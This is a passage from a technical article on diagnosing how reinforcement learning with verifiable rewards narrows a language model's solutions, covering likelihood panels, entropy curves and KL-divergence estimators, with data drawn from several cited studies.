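| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, accuracy rose by a factor of 5.6 while coverage fell by two thirds. The paper's text describes the rise as more than fiftyfold, which fits a start at step 25, not step 50. Coverage at step 275 was still slightly above the base model's, because the base model rarely produced a valid format and its solutions couldn't count until it learned to.

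Some of the later fall also involves answer format. Of the 91 problems solved at step 50, 33 had no readable answer in any of the 320 samples at step 275. But coverage also fell on the 58 problems solved at both steps, from 0.564 to 0.286, so the model was also losing alternative solutions to problems it could still solve.

To locate the loss, the study teacher-forced solver-built solutions at an early and a late checkpoint and split each solution at its first arithmetic operator. In a separate test, it gave the late policy a short opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and counted how often the policy completed a valid solution in that family.

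| | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Steps compared for likelihood | 25 and 275 | 25 and 450 |
| Solutions scored | 1,530 | 232 |
| Rise in NLL per token before the first operator | 4.50 nats | 8.08 nats |
| Rise in NLL per token from there on | 0.28 nats | 0.71 nats |
| Late policy's completion rate without an opening | 0.018 | 0.104 |
| Late policy's completion rate with an opening | 0.212 | 0.188 |

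In the PPO run, the opening lost 16 times as much log-likelihood per token as the rest of the solution. In total, the opening lost 8.50 nats and the rest lost 3.06, a ratio of only 2.8, because the opening has fewer tokens. The per-token figures show how concentrated the change was, and the totals show how much each part contributed to the fall of the whole solution. The largest change at any one position was 7.5 nats, on the number that determines the family.

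The completion rates support the idea that the late policy could still use many families it no longer started. Once the first number and operator are fixed, about 7% of the possible ways to finish the arithmetic reach the target, so the PPO policy's rate of 21% was well above chance. At step 50, the rate with the same kind of opening was 11%. The late policy completed 53% of attempts even for 28 families that had been fairly common at step 50 but never appeared in 320 samples at step 275.

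That recovery was more limited in a larger set of 276 families that the policy never started on its own, where the completion rate was only 9%. In the GRPO run, naming an opening lowered the chance of reaching any valid solution from 43% to 35%. A supplied opening can show that a method is still available, but it also puts the model in a position it might not have reached on its own.

The two tests also give conflicting results for the part after the opening. The PPO policy became better at completing solutions from a given start, yet the solver's exact continuations became 0.28 nats per token less likely. The policy was presumably finishing the arithmetic in different words or by other routes within the family. A falling likelihood curve therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy has become worse at completing solutions.

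### Were the openings already unlikely?

A serious objection to the size of the likelihood loss is that the solver-built openings in the GRPO run were already unlikely at step 25, so they had little probability to lose, however much their NLL rose. Their NLL rose from 6.84 nats per token at step 25, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 900 for each token, to 14.92 nats by step 450, or about 1 in 3 million.

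General sharpening also strongly affects unlikely tokens. If training doubled every gap between logits, likely tokens would become more likely and unlikely ones less likely throughout the text. A token with an NLL of 6.84 nats would move to about 13.7 if one alternative held nearly all the remaining probability. Sharpening that does not target openings could therefore produce most of the observed change. The NLL of the GRPO openings rose by 8.08 nats and that of the remaining text by 0.71, but the relative increases were much closer, at factors of 2.2 and 1.7.

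Sampling freely from the policy tests for narrowing without relying on the solver's wording. In the same GRPO run, valid samples covered 93% of the possible families at step 25 and 57% at step 450. The policy stopped using openings it had used earlier, so the narrowing is not an artefact of unnatural text.

Solutions written by the models themselves lead to a similar conclusion about where the change occurs, though the numbers are much smaller. The study compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with its RLVR-trained version, the same comparison that illustrated source bias earlier. The fall in likelihood of the base model's solutions plus the rise in likelihood of the trained model's solutions roughly equals the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, so source bias becomes part of the measurement. On every benchmark, the models differed more per token before the first calculation,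 by 0.19 to 0.34 nats. The difference was spread over a broad early stretch of the solution rather than concentrated in a single token.

One school-level problem is an example of such a change. Henry has 110 cookies after baking too many and dropping some, and the question is how many he baked last year. Working backwards from 110 and setting up an algebraic equation both give the right answer. The base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never did so in 64 responses, and in 53 of them it set up the same algebraic equation.

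The evidence supports a real loss of alternative openings, but it does not show that openings generally lose 11 or 16 times as much likelihood as later text, because those ratios depend on the solver's template and on very short puzzle solutions. Each kind of run was also done only once, and the PPO run sampled a single rollout per prompt.

Averaging layers 20–28 of the step-275 PPO model with the same layers from step 50 recovered some of the lost coverage, raising it from 0.111 to 0.152 without a measurable loss of accuracy. Asking for a different method in the prompt added only 0.014. Supervised fine-tuning on several solutions per problem reached a coverage of 0.709 with 33% accuracy, compared with 0.268 and 43% for the late GRPO model. Learning the task therefore doesn't require such a narrow policy, although the fine-tuned model was trained on examples of the variety that the test measured.

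### Falling likelihood in tool-using agents

Correct responses can also lose likelihood because the policy is becoming less certain about everything it writes. Deng, Li and colleagues studied this in models that learn to answer questions with a search engine (*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, 2025). In their GRPO run, the likelihood of correct responses was flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward rose throughout. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly, and training collapsed.

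These curves came from the current policy's own responses, so the texts changed during training. The average log-probability of a policy's own samples is the negative of its entropy, so a falling curve shows that the distribution is spreading out. Token entropy did rise in these runs, slowly and then sharply, while response length hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues saw the opposite process, in which old solutions lost likelihood because the policy was concentrating on others. The likelihood of a fixed panel would fall in both cases, so a curve for fresh responses is also needed to distinguish them.

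Deng and colleagues also measured how one update affected fixed texts, applying the single-update test described earlier for mathematics to the first 50 training questions. At checkpoints from steps 120 to 140, the update made the correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions that had both correct and incorrect responses, even though it was supposed to reinforce the correct ones.

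The likelihood of the first action started above that of the second but fell faster, and was lower from about step 110. The likely cause is that correct and incorrect responses often begin with the same good search, so penalising an incorrect response also penalises that search. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses had a first search that returned the same documents as a correct response. In Countdown, by contrast, the openings that lost likelihood were ones the policy had stopped sampling.

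Ordinary GRPO collapsed at around step 200. Adding a weak penalty for lowering the likelihood of responses with zero or positive advantage delayed the collapse to about step 220, and with a stronger penalty training was still stable at step 500. This is evidence that the falling likelihood contributes to the collapse, although such a penalty also restrains the policy in other ways.

A panel for tool-using agents needs to include the tool's saved output along with the model's text. At each checkpoint, the saved output should be in the context, but only the tokens the model wrote should count towards the score. Rerunning a search, for example, could return different documents and change the likelihood of everything that follows.

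### A guide to the patterns

The table gives invented changes for one problem where accuracy rises from 40% to 80%. The base model uses a common correct method 30% of the time and a less common correct method 10%. Each number is the average change in total log-probability for a random set of base-model samples of that kind.

| Pattern | Common correct | Less common correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
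| No drift | +0.7 | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| Both groups fall | −5.0 | −5.0 | −6.8 |
| Only correct ones fall | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Pairs separate | +0.9 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Only the opening moves | +1.0 | −4.0, nearly all in the opening | −1.1 |

When correct and incorrect solutions both become less likely, it is usually because the policy has moved away from the base model's wording. The gap between the two groups is more informative than either curve alone. If rewording has lowered both by the same amount, the gap should equal the change in the log-odds of a correct answer, which is log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.4/0.6) = 1.8 nats here. The second row has exactly that gap, so a shared shift of 5.7 nats can explain it without the model having lost any method. If fresh responses are also becoming less likely under the policy that wrote them, that policy is spreading out, and the run may be heading for the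 kind of collapse that Deng and colleagues observed.

If only the correct solutions lose likelihood, the results should be checked for mistakes. This pattern is impossible for random base-model samples when accuracy has risen, because the incorrect samples must then lose likelihood on average. The likely causes are a changed prompt template, wrong labels, too few samples, or an average over prompts that hides differences in how their accuracy changed. If accuracy on the same prompts has also fallen, the model may be forgetting how to solve them. This reasoning does not apply to solutions written by humans or solvers, or to a selected group such as near misses, which can become more common while other errors disappear. Scoring a few unselected base-model samples for every prompt makes the check possible.

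Self-reinforcement should make the two curves in a pair separate. d'Aliberti and colleagues split the probability of a correct method into the total probability of a correct response and the method's share of that total. The total cancels in the pair log-ratio, leaving only the change in shares. In the fourth row, the common method's share of correct responses has grown from 75% to about 96%. Wording pairs and samples sorted by method can help rule out the possibility that only the wording changed.

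If only the likelihood of the opening falls, the model may have stopped choosing a method that it can still carry out. A change in the opening can affect more responses than a later change, which affects only the responses that reach that point. Huang and colleagues therefore weight each change in a token's probability by the probability of the text before it. The starting probability matters as much as the size of the drop in nats. An opening that falls from 30% to 3% loses 2.3 nats and shifts 27% of the model's responses to other openings, while one that falls from 0.1% to 0.00003% loses 8.1 nats but shifts only about 0.1%. Counting how often the opening appears in free samples shows whether the model has stopped using the method, and having the model continue from the opening shows whether it can still complete the solution.

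## Adding entropy curves

Likelihood curves cover only the solutions in the panel. Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are over everything it could write, so it can also reveal narrowing among solutions outside the panel. Training programs usually log entropy as a single number per step, which combines several effects.

### Next-token entropy

The entropy of the next token at one position is

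H(s) = −Σ_v p(v | s) log p(v | s)

where s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.4 for the uneven one.

Computing the exact entropy requires no sampling, because the forward pass that scores a reference solution already produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The scoring program only has to apply the softmax, compute the entropy sum and save one extra number per position.

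The negative log-probability of the sampled token is an estimate of the entropy that takes less compute. *No Free Lunch* (2025) writes the entropy both ways, since the two agree on average. For a single token, the estimate is very noisy. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.11 nats nine times out of ten and 2.30 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.66, about twice the entropy. Averaging over 10,000 such independent tokens cuts the error to about 0.007 nats, which is accurate enough for a batch average, but the estimate at any particular position is still just as noisy.

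The estimate also works only on tokens sampled from the current policy. The negative log-probability of a panel token is not an entropy, and the two can move in opposite directions. If the base model splits 50–50 between two tokens and a later checkpoint splits 90–10, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, but the average negative log-probability of tokens sampled from the base model at that position rises from 0.69 to 1.20 nats. So when panel likelihoods fall, entropy helps show whether the policy is concentrating on other texts or spreading out.

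### Three curves with one name

| Curve | Texts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout entropy | New responses at each checkpoint | Average next-token uncertainty in what the policy now writes |
| Panel entropy | The same saved texts at each checkpoint | Average next-token uncertainty at fixed positions |
| Answer or solution-type entropy | New responses, sorted into groups | Spread of responses over the groups |

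Rollout entropy is the entropy usually plotted during training. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) defines it as token entropy averaged over responses the policy has just sampled. Both the policy and the sampled responses change between checkpoints, and either change can move the curve.

Suppose a model solves half its problems in code, with an average token entropy of 0.1 nats, and the other half in prose, with an average of 0.4. If the responses have equal lengths, rollout entropy is 0.25 nats. Training then moves the split to 10% code and 90% prose without changing anything the model does after that choice. Rollout entropy rises to 0.37 nats, even though the model has become more certain about whether to use code or prose.

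Panel entropy removes this effect because each position has the same preceding text at every checkpoint. With unselected base-model samples as the fixed texts, the change in rollout entropy splits exactly into two parts:

1. Measure the change in entropy on the base-model samples between the base model and checkpoint t. This part comes from the policy.
2. At checkpoint t, subtract the entropy on the base-model samples from the entropy on new rollouts. This part comes from the texts.

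In the example, almost all of the 0.12-nat rise is in the second part. Panel entropy can also mislead, because the policy may stop visiting the saved positions, and its uncertainty there is then weak evidence about the text it generates.

Fewer published studies measure entropy at fixed positions than on rollouts. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics and computed its entropy on the text of test prompts. Entropy fell and then levelled off, and it fell more on competition mathematics prompts than on instruction-following prompts. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, sampled eight actions from each policy at the same 54 held-out states. Action entropy was higher than the base policy's after the study's own search-based training, and lower than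 the base policy's after training with ARPO, an online reinforcement-learning method.

Answer entropy and solution-type entropy use the same formula, with the share of responses in each group in place of the token probabilities. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) shows that the entropy of complete responses, among those that are correct and have valid reasoning, equals the entropy over solution strategies plus the average entropy within each strategy. A model that settles on one wording per strategy loses only the within-strategy entropy.

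Small samples miss rare strategies, so strategy entropy estimated from them is too low on average. As accuracy rises, a fixed number of responses contains more correct ones, so the estimate can rise even if the true entropy doesn't. Using the same number of correct responses per problem at every checkpoint avoids this.

### Does accuracy follow entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, reported a simple relation between rollout entropy H and validation accuracy R:

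R = −a exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, for example, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 38% at 0.1. Its maximum is 40%, at zero entropy.

The experiments covered 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Curves fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

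The early prediction is better evidence than the fit. Entropy falls and accuracy rises quickly at first, then both level off, and a two-parameter curve can fit many pairs of quantities that behave this way. Cui and colleagues limit the formula to runs without an entropy bonus or similar intervention, and say it may not be universal.

Their explanation for the fall in entropy is related to self-reinforcement. For a small update, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

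ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p(v), Δz(v))

where Δz(v) is the change in token v's logit and the covariance weights tokens by their probabilities. Entropy falls when updates raise the logits of tokens that were already likely, and rises when they favour rare ones. The derivation holds the visited positions fixed, so strictly it describes panel entropy, not the rollout entropy in the formula. The approximation still predicts the direction well. Yu and colleagues found that it was right for 95.5% of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, leaving out failed training.

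Later studies agree that entropy often falls as accuracy rises, but they don't agree that one determines the other. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition exam, rose higher than without the bonus. This shows that a model can improve without losing entropy, which is consistent with the formula because the formula excludes such interventions. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged across benchmarks from −0.89 for coding problems to +0.63 for instruction following, and was +0.42 for AIME 2024.

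Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on two Qwen2.5 models. GTPO, a variant of GRPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the models still solved 61% and 71% of MATH500 problems. Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy, ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, but its training broke down at 7 billion. Each combination ran only once, so the exact rankings are uncertain, but higher entropy did not guarantee higher accuracy.

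Results on starting entropy also conflict. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that models with lower entropy before reinforcement learning did worse after it. The paper limits this warning to cases where entropy reflects concentration on plausible correct continuations. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) ran GRPO on geometry problems from one high-entropy and two low-entropy starting models, and found no detectable difference in their final pass@16 scores (73.4%, 72.4% and 73.5%).

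Averaging may explain part of the relation between accuracy and entropy. At all 12 endpoints that Yu and colleagues report, incorrect responses had higher token entropy than correct ones. Incorrect responses come disproportionately from hard questions, so Yu and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect responses to the same questions, and the difference remained clear at 10 of the 12 endpoints. If correct responses average 0.2 nats and incorrect ones 0.4, a rise in accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers overall entropy from 0.32 to 0.24 nats without any change within either group. Separate curves for correct and incorrect responses show how much of a fall in entropy comes from this change in the mix of responses.

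### More uncertain tokens, fewer answers

Token entropy can rise even while final answers become less varied. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per problem on five mathematics benchmarks from several RLVR-trained models and their starting models.

| Trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
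| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |

Answer entropy fell in every case, but token entropy rose in two and fell in two. AceReason and Skywork share a starting model, yet Skywork ended with lower token entropy and slightly higher answer entropy than AceReason. A token-entropy curve is therefore an unreliable measure of how varied the final answers are.

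Wu and colleagues suggest that longer or more elaborate reasoning might add decision points and so raise token entropy. Greater length could explain the rise for DAPO but not for ProRL, whose responses became shorter. The entropy of a complete response is the expected sum of its token entropies, so multiplying average token entropy by average length gives a rough total. For ProRL, this total falls from about 4,600 to 3,400 nats even though the per-token average rises.

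The fall in answer entropy is also weaker evidence of a collapse onto fewer distinct solutions than Wu and colleagues take it to be. Most of these problems have a single right answer, so higher accuracy alone reduces answer entropy. If wrong answers are spread evenly over ten values, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% cuts answer entropy from 2.05 to 0.96 nats, even if every correct derivation keeps its share of the correct responses. Detecting a loss of methods requires measuring entropy over types of correct solution.

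### Why averages hide the important tokens

Most tokens in a solution continue a sentence or calculation whose direction is already settled. Suppose a 600-token solution contains one real choice between two methods, and training moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 99–1. Entropy at that token falls from 0.69 to 0.06 nats, but average entropy over the solution falls by only 0.001 nats, even though the model has nearly abandoned one of the methods.

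Changes in actual models are similarly concentrated. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the next-token distributions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RLVR. The distributions were almost identical at most positions, even in a run without a KL penalty, but differed substantially at a small minority. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 across the top 0.02%. A few tokens can therefore cause much of the change in entropy.

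Average entropy can also move in the opposite direction to the frequency of high-entropy tokens. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) tracked entropy in a model that reasons about images. Between steps 140 and 220, the average fell while tokens with an entropy above 6.8 became more common.

Plotting selected panel positions separately makes such changes visible. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that steer or connect reasoning steps, such as "first", "because" and "however". Not every uncertain word is a choice of method, so for each method pair a person can mark the token that commits the solution to its method, ideally before training. In Countdown, the first number and operation do this. Choosing the positions where the base model is most uncertain creates a bias, because positions picked for extreme values under one model tend to look less extreme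 under another.

### Following the top candidates

Even at one position, entropy reduces the whole distribution to a single number, so different distributions can have the same entropy. If one token has probability 0.9 and 40 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for two tokens at 50% each. Recording the probabilities of the top few candidates distinguishes these cases.

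In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tracked these candidates while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at every position in new rollouts, then averaged them by rank. Under GRPO, the gap between the top candidate and the rest widened, and the models sampled the top candidate more often. This trend was stronger when they trained only on correct responses. It slowed but did not stop when they trained only on incorrect ones, as expected from the squeezing effect.

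They also link the top candidates to the benefit of repeated sampling. If K responses reach the same position, the expected number of different next tokens is

Σ_v (1 − (1 − p_v)^K)

If eight responses each choose between two candidates with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the expected number of distinct candidates chosen is 1.57. At 99% and 1%, it is 1.08, so nearly all eight responses continue the same way.

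A toy problem from the same paper shows why restoring entropy is not enough. The policy chooses one of four actions at each of three steps, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. GRPO converged to one of the six. Adding an entropy bonus recovered all six but also made unrewarded actions more likely, and accuracy was only 48%. Peng and colleagues' method, which spreads reinforcement over the most likely candidates, kept all six with 100% accuracy.

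*SPS* describes the squeezing effect as an underlying cause of entropy collapse and tests how it affects repeated sampling. The study measured pass@128 on the AIME 2025 exam every 100 steps as GRPO trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. The score did not improve steadily in any of the three runs. By the end of training on 3,000 questions, GRPO had lowered average pass@128 over five competitions from 40.0% to 36.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but raised it from 34.7% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

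The study's hypothesis is that the smaller model starts with a sharper distribution, which GRPO sharpens further. The pass@128 scores cannot confirm this, but measuring candidate probabilities for both models would test it directly. Alternating GRPO with training on the model's own rollouts, especially the less likely ones, gave a higher average than GRPO alone in five of the six combinations of model size and training-set size. This supports the idea that concentration was limiting the models, though it doesn't separate squeezing from other causes.

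Rank curves can also miss drift, because the top token at step 500 may not be the same token as at step 0. For a panel, it is better to save the base model's five most likely tokens at each position and track the log-probabilities of those same tokens, which take up about 19 megabytes per checkpoint for the example panel. A token from outside the original five can become the most likely, so the current top token is worth saving too. *Rebellious Student* (2026) makes a related comparison at positions where the trained and base models differ strongly. It measures how much their lists of top tokens overlap and how unlikely the trained model's top token was under the base model.

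### What entropy leaves out

Entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which token or solution has each one, so it stays the same when two solutions swap probabilities. Unlike the pair log-ratio, it cannot show which of two solutions has become more likely relative to the other.

Entropy also does not show whether the favoured answer is correct. A model that always gives the right answer and one that always gives the same wrong answer both have an answer entropy of zero. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low token entropy as the only reward, without checking any answers. That reward treats confidence in right and wrong answers equally, so the entropy curve could not have revealed whether reasoning improved. Ordinary RLVR can raise confidence in wrong answers too. Jin and colleagues found that, after GRPO, average log-probabilities were higher for both correct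 and incorrect responses, and the gap between them was smaller.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement-learning runs, describes both ways of misreading the curve. In some runs, low entropy accompanied useful sharpening, while in another, entropy stayed high and accuracy fluctuated. It recommends reading entropy together with validation accuracy.

Measuring entropy only over types of correct solution removes the doubt about whether the solutions are correct, but it still doesn't show which type became more likely. Yu and colleagues found that the range of correct strategies narrowed somewhat in every trained model for which they could report a result.

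## Measuring distance from the base model

The KL divergence from the base model compares each response's probability with the base model's probability for the same response, so unlike entropy, it changes when two solutions swap probabilities. If the base model gives one solution 30% of the time and another 10%, a swap raises the divergence from zero to 0.22 nats. Like entropy, KL divergence also covers solutions missing from the panel. However, much of it can come from wording, so measuring drift requires splitting the divergence into parts.

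### Two directions

KL divergence has two versions, which usually give different values:

KL(π_t ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π_t(y | x) log [π_t(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

KL(π₀ ‖ π_t) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π_t(y | x)]

The KL divergence between a checkpoint π_t and the base model π₀ can be measured in two directions, and the model written first supplies the samples. Estimating KL(π_t ‖ π₀), or checkpoint-sampled KL, requires new rollouts from every checkpoint. Estimating KL(π₀ ‖ π_t), or base-sampled KL, requires one set of base-model responses, which can be reused for every checkpoint. The estimate is the mean drop in the log-likelihood of those responses from the base model to the checkpoint.

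The two versions behave very differently when a method disappears. Suppose the base model uses a method 10% of the time, and training makes it rarer while scaling everything else up in proportion.

| Method's share at the checkpoint | Checkpoint-sampled KL | Base-sampled KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.0001% | 0.11 | 1.06 |

When a checkpoint stops using one of the base model's methods, checkpoint-sampled KL levels off because the checkpoint's rollouts almost never contain that method. Base-sampled KL keeps growing, so it is better at detecting abandoned solutions. The reverse holds for a method that the base model almost never used and the checkpoint now favours.

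### Estimating KL from samples

Neither sum is computable, since each runs over every possible response. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways to estimate KL from individual samples. For a rollout y from the checkpoint, let r = π₀(y | x) / π_t(y | x). The estimators are:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = (log r)² / 2
- k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average differs slightly from the KL divergence. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero because r averages 1 over the checkpoint's rollouts. It also keeps k3 from going negative.

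The earlier example with five responses and β = 0.5 has a true checkpoint-sampled KL of 0.328 nats.

| Estimator | Correct rollout (88% of samples) | Incorrect rollout (12%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.57 | −1.43 | 0.328 | 0.65 |
| k2 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 0.264 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.13 | 1.76 | 0.328 | 0.53 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2 had a bias of 0.2%. With a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 had a bias of 25%. k3 was the best choice in this test.

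k3 can fail badly on whole responses from language models. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared a GPT-2 model before and after tuning it to write positive film reviews. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3's spread came from rare negative reviews, which were much more likely under the original model. A single response with r = 10,000 has a k3 value of nearly 10,000 nats. k3 is still unbiased in theory, so Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical instability in calculating r.

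Their own estimator uses a statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average:

1. Sample a response from the checkpoint.
2. At each position, compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.
3. Add up the values over the response, then average over responses.

Suppose the checkpoint gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the base model gives each 50%. At that position, k1 is 0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 otherwise, whereas the new estimator is always 0.37. The new estimator varies only with which texts the checkpoint samples. Amini and colleagues prove that it is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than k1's. In their test its standard deviation was 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples as k1 for the same accuracy. As with exact entropy, the extra computation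 is small.

Training code often applies k3 to single tokens, where extreme ratios are less of a problem, but it still works only on samples from the right model. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction on text from any other source. It therefore does not measure the policy's distance from the base model when applied to human-written or solver-built reference solutions.

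### Length and position

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its positions, so it grows with length. If an early checkpoint writes 600 tokens with an average divergence of 0.005 nats, the total is 3 nats. If a later one writes 1,800 tokens with an average of 0.004 nats, the per-token average has fallen but the total has risen to 7.2 nats. The total measures how far apart the two distributions over responses are. The per-token average is easier to compare between runs with different response lengths, but it can hide that a few positions account for most of the change.

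*Sparse but Critical* measured this concentration in two RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with GRPO and the other with DAPO, a variant without a KL penalty. The study ran the base and trained models over the trained model's responses to AIME 2024 problems and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions at each position. This divergence is a symmetric relative of KL that ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the GRPO model and more than 83% for the DAPO model. On average, it was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. The study normally removed unlikely tokens before comparing distributions, which could hide small differences, but estimates of the full distributions gave similar results.

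To test whether the few divergent positions affected accuracy, the study let the base model write responses but took the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per response, about 4% of the text, with the GRPO model's choices raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, roughly the GRPO model's own level. Matching the DAPO model took 280 replacements per response and raised accuracy to over 44%. When the GRPO model wrote the responses instead, substituting 29 base-model tokens per response was enough to erase its gain.

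The swaps show that the gain in accuracy comes from changes at the divergent positions. Some of those changes could still be drift, because many of the base model's substitutes looked equally reasonable to a human reader. The swaps do not distinguish drift from the changes that raised accuracy.

The concentration also develops during training. On fixed responses from the last checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter DAPO run, the largest divergences grew faster than the typical ones. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator already calculates the divergence at each position, and saving these values would show the same pattern in other runs.

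### Scoring new outputs under the base model

Another way to use likelihood is to score the trained model's new responses under the base model. This shows whether training has led to text that was unlikely at the start, but it measures only part of the distance:

KL(π_t ‖ π₀) = average NLL of the checkpoint's rollouts under the base model − entropy of the checkpoint's whole responses

The perplexity test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses only the first term, averaged over tokens. The trained model's responses resembled the base model's more predictable ones. The paper concludes that the base model already had the trained model's reasoning paths.

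However, low perplexity does not imply a small distance. Suppose the base model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the trained model always takes the more likely one. The average NLL under the base model falls from 0.61 to 0.36 nats, so the trained model's text is more likely under the base model than the base model's own text is, on average. But the trained model's entropy at that position is zero, so the KL divergence is 0.36 nats. Ten such choices in a response would add up to 3.6 nats. The perplexity test is good evidence that training did not produce strange new text, at least on its two problems, but it can't show that the distribution stayed close to the base model's.

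Length matters even more for agents that act over many turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' actions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Under the base model, the trained agent's actions had an average NLL of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the base model's own actions. The two distributions overlapped heavily. The gap of 1.95 nats per action is modest, but it adds up to 39 nats over 20 actions.

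For whole trajectories, Zhu and colleagues summed the log-probability under the trained model minus the log-probability under the base model. This total reached about 228 nats on the trained agent's successful trajectories and 26 on the base model's. They suggest that training makes the model better at combining locally plausible actions into long, successful sequences. The trajectory total also includes the reasoning before each action, so the two measurements don't cover the same text.

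The value of 26 is hard to reconcile with direct sampling from the base model. The identity for correct base-model samples limits the average gain in log-likelihood to log(1/ρ₀), where ρ₀ is the base model's success rate, so a gain of 26 nats would require a success rate below about one in 200 billion. Sampling at a temperature below 1 may explain the value and could also inflate the 228, so neither total is a clean estimate of KL. A large total also wouldn't show that the base model can't succeed, since it may reach the goal through other actions or wording.

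### Splitting the divergence by correctness

The base model with its wrong answers removed is the zero-drift policy at 100% accuracy. Dymetman points out that checkpoint-sampled KL to this policy can't measure the drift of a checkpoint that gives any wrong answer. The policy gives that answer a probability of zero, so the KL is infinite.

Splitting the ordinary KL divergence avoids the problem. For a given prompt, let p be the checkpoint's success rate and p₀ the base model's. A plus sign marks a model restricted to correct responses, and a minus sign marks one restricted to incorrect responses.

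1. A correct response has probability p × π_t⁺(y) under the checkpoint and p₀ × π₀⁺(y) under the base model.
2. Its log-ratio is therefore log(p / p₀) + log[π_t⁺(y) / π₀⁺(y)].
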